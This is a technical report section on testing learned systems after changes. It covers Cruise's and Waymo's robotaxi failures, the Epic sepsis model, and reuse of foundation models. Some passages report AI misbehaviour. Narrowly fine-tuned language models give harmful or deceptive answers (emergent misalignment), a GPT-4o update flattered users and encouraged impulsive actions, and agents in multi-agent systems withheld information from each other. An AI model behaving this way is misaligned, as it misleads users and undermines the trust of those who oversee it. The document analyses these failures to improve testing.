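NAVSIM score = collisions × staying on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

A higher score is better on each part, including collisions. The progress score predicted closed-loop results much better (0.83) than the collision score did (0.45). One reason is that the eight methods had nearly the same collision scores, all between 97.8 and 99.5. Another is that a slight delay, which barely lowers the score in a four-second open-loop test, can make a car miss a green light and fall further behind over a whole route.

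The closed-loop score penalizes slow driving, so it does not measure safety alone. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight methods but came fifth in closed loop. Anyone choosing software for its safety should examine closed-loop collisions separately and ignore small gaps in driving score, because the same model's score can vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs.

The paper also cites research by Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of models, but not across families. A team comparing two versions of its own model can therefore learn more from open-loop tests than a team choosing between unrelated designs. Guan and colleagues recommend using at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. The recordings contain real scenes, but they are a poor way to evaluate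 a planner that acts differently from the human driver but just as safely.

### Cruise: what the car did after the collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, Smart Cities Dive reported. She was seriously injured.

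Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Exponent found the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. But Carrier Management (2024) reported that once the pedestrian had fallen, little of her body except her legs was in the lidar's view, and the car failed to locate her.

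A separate part of the software, the collision detection subsystem, determined the car's response after an impact. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the response depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. This time the subsystem wrongly classified the impact as coming from the side and commanded the car to pull over. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact, but only if nobody is under the car, and the perception system could not guarantee this because it had lost track of the pedestrian.

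The car stopped dragging her because of another misreading. According to the technical report, quoted in The Autopian, the left rear wheel was spinning on top of the pedestrian's leg and so turned at a different speed from the others. A diagnostic classified this as a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car. ispace's Moon lander had also treated a correct reading as a sensor fault, but in that case the error caused the crash.

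A benchmark that ends each run at the first collision cannot test what a car does after a collision, and NAVSIM's scoring is designed to imitate that rule. To expose the fault in Cruise's software, engineers had to simulate a collision with a person low on the ground and let the simulation continue until the car had stopped for good. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running many simulations of similar circumstances. It then recalled 950 units of software going back to October 2021. Cruise reported that the car would have remained stationary with the new version, which it installed first in test cars with human supervisors.

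Cruise's dealings with regulators did further damage. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a law firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) released. In meetings that day, Cruise relied on a video to reveal the dragging and did not mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Koopman (2024) records that many of the company's leaders lost their jobs and that it cut its workforce by 24%. Outsiders can rarely inspect learned software, so their judgement of its safety depends on how fully the company reports what the software did.

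### Waymo: closed freeway lanes

During 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
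| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with updated software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, of 4,488 vehicles |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events up to June, and Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) gives the counts from October onwards. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It has stopped driverless freeway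 trips nationwide while it works on a remedy.

Waymo attributed the May incidents to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A test of whether perception recognises cones and signs could find the second fault but not the first, because a car may recognise a closed lane and enter it anyway. An earlier recall in 2026 had a similar cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars on faster roads could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, slow down, and still not stop.

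The incidents also came in clusters, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. All the cars run much the same software, so a closure that one car mishandles, others can mishandle too. The same weakness disabled identical backups on Ariane 5 and in British air traffic control.

The June update was meant to make cars better at recognising construction zones, prioritising them and slowing down for them. At least eleven more incidents followed. These may have had a different cause, but either way the checks before 25 June did not cover all the conditions the cars later met.

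Waymo's other November recall concerned directions from police officers and emergency workers. Claims Journal reported that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view. As with Cruise's bus, the software had to keep estimating the state of something its sensors could no longer detect.

### What Waymo's crash record adds

These incidents are compatible with a good overall record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers notes that Waymo also puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

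An average over so many miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose that one mile in 1,000 passes a freeway closure, and that on those miles the cars are ten times as likely as a human driver to cause an injury. On all other miles, their risk is 18% of a human's. Their overall risk is then:

(0.999 × 0.18) + (0.001 × 10) ≈ 0.19

The published reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

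The comparison has other limits. It counts only crashes, so it misses errors such as driving through a construction zone without hitting anyone. It ends before the incidents of October and November. The miles come from many versions of the software, and the next version may behave differently, as happened with school buses. Deaths are also too rare for firm conclusions. US drivers are involved in roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, so an ordinary fleet would have about three in 270 million miles.

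The record is strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same kinds of road, although Waymo did the analysis. It provides little evidence of whether a particular release can handle a closed freeway lane. California could therefore reasonably ban the cars from freeways while leaving them on city streets.

### Separate stages or a single network

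Some developers avoid interfaces between stages by training one network to go from sensor data to a planned path. Such an end-to-end network has no hand-written rule like the one in Uber's 2018 software, which discarded an object's history when its label changed. It can also use details that a label leaves out, such as a half-hidden shape that might be a person. Developers can train the whole network on the quality of its plans, which tends to make it most accurate about the objects that affect those plans.

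However, interfaces also let engineers inspect assumptions. Cruise could identify the subsystem that misread the collision, and Waymo could trace the school-bus fault to its new predictions, because those parts had outputs with a defined meaning. In a single network, an error such as wrongly representing the car as blocking a bus may exist only as a pattern across thousands of numbers. If the network has no labeled tracks or internal interfaces, engineers can't replace the labels on a recorded track or write interface contracts.

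A common compromise is a single network that outputs its detections and predictions along with its plan. This helps only if the plan depends on them. A network could detect a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through that person. Engineers can test for this dependence by deleting the pedestrian from the intermediate result and seeing whether the plan changes.

The evidence does not settle whether end-to-end planners or separate stages work better. Hand-written planning rules did better in the nuPlan results, but the simulator may have inflated their scores. The 2026 comparison of NAVSIM scores mostly covered end-to-end planners, so it cannot show whether separate stages would do better. The recalls involved software with identifiable parts, but that may only be because those were the designs carrying passengers.

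When driving software is built in separate stages, it is tempting to retest only the stage that changed. With a single network, the need to repeat every test is obvious, because retraining can alter anything the network does. In both cases, it makes sense to check the final plan against a simple rule, such as never passing a school bus while its red lights are flashing. This check works however the software arrived at the plan, but it still relies on something to detect the lights.

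### A test sequence for a changed stage

These tests run from cheap to expensive, and each can find faults that the previous ones miss.

| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recordings through the old and new versions of the stage | Changed outputs, runs of errors, and errors in the car's path | How later stages respond to the changes |
| Replay the same recordings through the whole system | Changed plans, such as moving off beside a stopped school bus | What would happen next if the car followed the new plan |
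| Closed-loop simulation with recorded traffic | Small errors that grow as the car leaves its recorded path | How other drivers would react |
| Closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic | Trouble when merging, giving way or driving too cautiously | Assumptions that the planner and the simulated traffic share, and effects on real sensors |
| Closed-course trials | Faults in real sensors, brakes and timing | Situations that nobody thought to stage |
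| Supervised driving on public roads | Situations that nobody thought of | Rare events, and the outcome whenever the supervisor steps in |

The second test might have caught Waymo's school-bus fault if the recordings included enough complete stops, because a new plan to drive on would be easy to spot in a recording of a car waiting for a bus. The simulations had to continue after a collision to catch Cruise's fault. In both cases the choice of scenes matters more than the number of miles, so the team should include every past incident and every situation in which a later stage acts on the changed output.

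Supervised driving is a weak test for rare faults. Testers need about 3 million supervised miles to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that appears once in a million miles, by the same arithmetic as for the UK flight plans. Each time supervisors take over, they should record what they thought the car was about to do, and engineers should rerun that moment in simulation without the intervention.

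When the new version is ready for driverless use, the team can install it in a few cars first and watch for faults that the tests missed. Waymo released its school-bus correction gradually, over 12 days. The team has to count failures per encounter, because a dozen wrong moves that look negligible over millions of miles may be alarming given the number of school buses the cars met. Waymo's engineers found the original fault in October 2025 while investigating why their cars were passing stopped school buses more often.

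## Putting a pretrained or foundation model into a new system

When Waymo changes one stage of its driving software, its engineers can retest everything around it. Many teams instead build on a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained. These teams have no access to the model's training data and no say in when it changes. A large pretrained model that is trained on broad data and used in many systems is called a foundation model.

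A pretrained model is a heritage component, so the procedure drawn from Ariane 5 would begin by listing its operating limits. Nobody can complete that list, because the limits depend on millions or billions of learned parameters. An integrator can only look for the limits that matter in a particular use.

### Inputs: preparation, conversion and precision

A model needs its inputs prepared exactly as they were in training. Suppose the code that trained an image classifier scaled each pixel to between 0 and 1, subtracted 0.5 and divided by 0.25, so the model only ever received values from −2 to 2. If a new system skips the scaling and supplies raw pixels from 0 to 255, the largest value becomes:

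(255 − 0.5) ÷ 0.25 = 1,018

On Ariane 5, an out-of-range number at least raised an exception. A pretrained classifier given input unlike its training data will probably return a label and a confidence score as usual, with nothing in the log to show a problem.

People who publish models often omit details that users need. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners who reuse models from Hugging Face, a large public library. The study identified three challenges: missing information, gaps between claimed and actual performance, and risks such as attacks hidden in a model. Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are, but the researchers' measurements across the library supported the findings.

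Moving a model between software frameworks can change what it computes. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, studied converters that translate models into ONNX, a shared format. About a third of 200 reported problems involved a converted model that computed something different from the original. Around 75% of the defects were in the stage that translates the model's individual operations. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often conversions fail. Users are also least likely to report a faulty model that still gives plausible answers.

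Numerical precision is a subtler problem. Engineers often store a model's numbers in a shorter format to save memory and time. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only multiples of 0.125. If a language model scores two possible next words at 20.05 and 20.01, both scores round to 20 and the difference is lost. The model may then output a different word, which may be harmless in itself, but every later word depends on it.

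Engineers can check for all three problems with little effort by running the same few hundred inputs through the original model and the installed one, then comparing the raw scores as well as the final answers. They need either reference outputs from the model's maker or a copy of the original running in its original setup.

### A different population: the Epic sepsis model

A model can work poorly for some people even when its inputs are prepared correctly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

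*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

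Patient Safety Solutions gives the study's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert) as 33% and its specificity (the share of other patients who did not) as 83%. In 1,000 stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would therefore:

- warn about 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis and miss 47;
- raise a false alarm for about 158 of the other 930.

Only about one warning in eight would be correct.

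The gap came from different definitions of sepsis as well as different patients. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic's accuracy claim was therefore about a different outcome from the one hospitals cared about. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Since doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, a model can score well this way without giving them any new information.

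Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* calculated an average of 0.65 but found that nearly all the variation came from differences between sites rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the model's performance at another hospital.

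Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It performed better than the first version on every measure at all four.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
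|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A threshold is part of the installed system, so each hospital has to set its own. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would face many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14.

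The last row of the table comes from an interface assumption. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because the scores vary too much without one. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. If Michigan counted those patients as missed, its 60% would fall to:

0.60 × (1 − 0.301) ≈ 42%

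Doctors may have recognised many of these patients without help. Still, the model's usefulness depends partly on how fast the hospital's laboratory works, which no test of the model alone would reveal. All four health systems had tuned the model before using it, so the study can't show how well it works untuned.

### Adaptation: narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on local data can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

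*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

They then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal signals in a direction associated with honesty. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's, but 24.2% and 20.8% of the answers, respectively, were still misaligned. A team that checked only honesty would have concluded that the repaired model was better than the original.

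Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from fine-tuning on a narrow task is broad but uneven, so a model can look normal on one set of questions and behave badly on another. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training and evaluation prompts, which helps explain how narrow training affects behavior on other tasks. Changing the training schedule did not produce a model that behaved clearly better and had learned the narrow task equally well.

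In the same work, the original model's internal activity on a question partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. A team might eventually use this to choose which questions to retest. For now, it should rerun the original model's full set of safety and behaviour tests after any fine-tuning, including tests that seem unrelated to the new task.

These experiments used training data chosen to cause trouble, so they don't show that fine-tuning on ordinary hospital records or customer emails would have a similar effect. The sepsis model is also a much simpler kind of program. In practice, the danger is that ordinary-looking training data could contain bad advice that nobody has noticed.

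### Combination: good changes that add up badly

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

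Part of the training rewards the model for answers that score well on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.6 points, and each of three new signals favours the flattering answer by 0.25:

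| New signals added | Advantage of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Any one | 0.35 |
| Any two | 0.10 |
| All three | −0.15 |

Each change passes a test on its own, and so does every pair. Training rewards flattery only when all three are present.

OpenAI did test the combined model, so testing the changes separately doesn't fully explain the failure. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and users' approval was a poor measure of it because people often enjoy flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. Perkin-Elmer's staff had likewise dismissed two warnings about Hubble's mirror because the warnings conflicted with results from the instrument they trusted most.

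OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days of completing the release. It now treats behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the usage figures look good.

Changing a model's written instructions can cause a similar problem, even if the model itself stays the same. In April 2026 Anthropic changed the instructions for Claude Code, its programming assistant, to limit the length of answers. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the limit, combined with other changes to the instructions, reduced coding quality. Engineers found this by removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

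Ten changes can combine in 1,023 ways, but a team releases only one combination. It can test all ten changes together, then retest with each one removed in turn, which takes 11 runs.

### Serving: the same model on different machines

Many integrators send requests to the supplier's servers instead of holding a copy of the model, so the component they depend on includes those servers and their software. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made its Claude models give worse answers.

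| Fault | What it affected |
|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to the wrong servers | Up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, in the worst hour on 31 August |
| A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted some output | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler error disrupted the choice of the next piece of text | Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

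InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware that need different optimisations, and that overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) records that the routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected only a small share of requests.

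Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had received bad answers.

Faults like these are hard to see in an average score. If a fault affects 16% of requests and lowers the share of correct answers among them from 90% to 80%, the overall score falls by only 1.6 points. In a test of 500 questions, chance can easily move the score by 2.6 points in either direction. Sending identical requests to every type of server and comparing the answers one by one reveals more.

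Anthropic promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them in more places. The software engineer Mike Hearn objected on Hacker News that this plan relied too heavily on evaluations, and that there seemed to be no unit test for the compiler fault. His objection is reasonable, because a test of one calculation can detect an error that would not show in a capable model's finished answer.

Another fault in Claude Code, in March 2026, shows how hard it can be to test a system realistically. Engineers meant the software to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it do so on every later turn as well, so Claude no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and an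 unrelated display change hid it in most sessions.

The model itself had not changed, and neither had Cloudflare's bot model when an oversized feature file disabled it. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public uses, and it plans to gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable.

### Several models working together

Some systems divide a task among several language-model agents, which pass instructions and results to one another. Each message is an interface, usually written in ordinary prose with no formal specification. If five agents work in sequence and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), assuming their errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

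In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. The systems often did little better than a single agent. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types, including agents withholding information that another agent needed, ignoring what another agent had told them, and stopping before the task was finished.

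The failure rates are out of date because they come from models of GPT-4o's generation. The types of failure are more likely to last, since even a more capable agent can't use a fact that the other agents don't pass on. Adding an agent to check the others' work helps less if it runs on the same model, because it may misread the task in the same way.

More recent research has focused on detecting these failures early and tracing their causes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures and uses the classification to detect problems before a task ends. It allows several labels for one failure because causes often interact. It also warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy. *DCFA* (2026) proposes a method for identifying what caused a failure, and describes current systems as still limited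 in robustness and stability.

Engineers can test how an agent handles messages by recording a successful run, then deleting one fact from a message, delaying the message or sending it twice. If a fact is missing, the agent should ask for it or stop rather than invent it.

### What suppliers must tell integrators in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires some of the information an integrator needs, through two sets of rules that apply from different dates.

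Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models (called foundation models in this report) to give integrators enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025 (CMS, 2026). Many free and open-source models are exempt.

Article 25 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. A company that turns a general system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then cooperate, which the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* now specifies as including technical documentation, "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting anyone from turning its system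 into a high-risk one, so an integrator should read the terms of use before starting work.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model or other part, stating what information and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source parts are exempt unless the part is a general-purpose model.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for easing the burden on companies. Until the rules apply, an integrator that wants the information covered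 by Article 25 has to negotiate for it.

Annex XII lists the minimum that the maker of a general-purpose model must document for integrators. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* is useful, but it leaves gaps at most of the hazards described above:

| Hazard | What the list requires | What an integrator still has to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Format and maximum size | Exact preparation steps, with sample inputs and outputs |
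| Population | Type and origin of the data | Results for groups or sites like the integrator's own |
| Adaptation | Architecture and number of parameters | Behaviour tests to repeat after fine-tuning |
| Serving | Relevant software versions | Hardware, numerical precision and differences between servers |
| Later changes | Release date | Notice of each change, and how long the old version will stay available |

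The law also gives little guidance on who should document a modified model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under July 2025 Commission guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only in some cases. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may well not be one of them, even though it can change a model's behaviour widely.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that an integrator that reaches a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's maker. An agent may also call a web search service while it runs, and the provider may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if the duties are too heavy or unclear, which would push integrators towards less suitable models. That risk is a good argument for standard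 contract terms, which the Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish.

### The case for a widely used model

Training its own model to avoid these risks could leave a team worse off, because a widely used model gets far more scrutiny. Independent researchers tested Epic's sepsis model at many hospitals, published its weaknesses and later confirmed that the second version was better. A model built for one hospital might have had the same faults for years without any outsider examining it. Millions of people used GPT-4o, and OpenAI could see within days that its update had gone wrong.

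Scrutiny often comes after a model is in use. Epic released the first version of its model in 2018, the Michigan study appeared in 2021, and Wong and colleagues published the first large test of the second version at several health systems in 2026. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Faults in a shared model also affect all its users at once.

A widely used model may not be the best performer. Wong and colleagues note that better results have been reported for some other sepsis models, including COMPOSER, than for Epic's second version. The comparison is loose because the patients differed.

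The other argument for foundation models is that broad training may help them cope with unfamiliar inputs. A language model can often understand a misspelt request that a narrow program would reject. This is useful, but it makes faults harder to notice, as it did when Claude recovered from errors its servers had introduced. The model may also have guessed at what an odd input means, and the guess can be wrong.

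Reuse is usually the better choice if the integrator can test the model locally and control when it changes. Without both, the model's reputation elsewhere is weak evidence of how it will perform in the new system.

### A procedure for admitting a reused model

1. **Record the version.** Include the model, any fine-tuning data, the code that prepares inputs, the instructions, thresholds, numerical precision and hardware. For a hosted model, get a fixed version from the supplier if possible, and save the answers to a standard set of requests so that later changes show up.
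2. **State the assumed use.** Write down who or what the inputs come from, which of them may be missing, exactly what the model predicts, and what people will do with the result.
3. **Test in the real configuration.** Use local data, the live connections and the people who will act on the output. Include missing inputs, long pauses and every type of server.
4. **Retest after any change.** This includes changes to the instructions, the supplier's servers, the population and neighbouring components. Repeat the behaviour tests as well as those for the task.
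5. **Plan for withdrawal.** Decide which results would stop the system, who can stop it, and what people will do without it.

Suppose a hospital with 20,000 encounters a year wants to use the second version of Epic's sepsis model. About 3.5% of its patients develop sepsis, or 700 a year. The hospital plans to set the threshold to catch 60% of these cases, or 420.

The number of false alarms depends on specificity, which was 94% at Emory and 83% at Michigan. Among the other 19,300 patients, the model would wrongly flag about 1,160 a year at Emory's rate or 3,280 at Michigan's. Nurses would have to assess roughly four or ten flagged patients a day, respectively. The hospital can't tell from the published results which rate to expect, so it has to find out before it plans the nurses' work.

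It also needs enough cases to trust its own test. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, it needs about:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 369 cases of sepsis

That is a little over six months of patients. The hospital could start with past records, but these can be misleading if they give the model a blood result before the laboratory had sent it. The hospital should therefore also run the model on live data for a while without showing staff the scores.

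| Step | What the hospital records or does | What would stop or delay the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model version, date and data of local tuning, threshold, source of each input | Epic can change the model without telling the hospital |
| Assumed use | Adults in the emergency department and on wards; a clinical definition of sepsis; a nurse assesses each flagged patient | Staff read a low score in the first hour as reassurance, even without a blood count |
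| Real configuration | Six months of silent running, with results for each department and the number of patients who lack an early blood count | The model catches too few cases before doctors recognise them, or flags more patients than nurses can assess |
| Retest | After a new model version, a new laboratory system or a change in how doctors order antibiotics | Nobody has the job of reporting such changes |
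| Withdrawal | A named doctor can turn off the alerts, and nurses return to a written screening checklist | Nurses can't carry out the checklist at the hospital's normal pace |

The withdrawal step is easy to neglect. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that depends on alerts in this way can't safely turn off a faulty model at short notice. Before the alerts go live, a hospital should have nurses work a few ordinary shifts with the checklist alone, and repeat this every year as new staff arrive.
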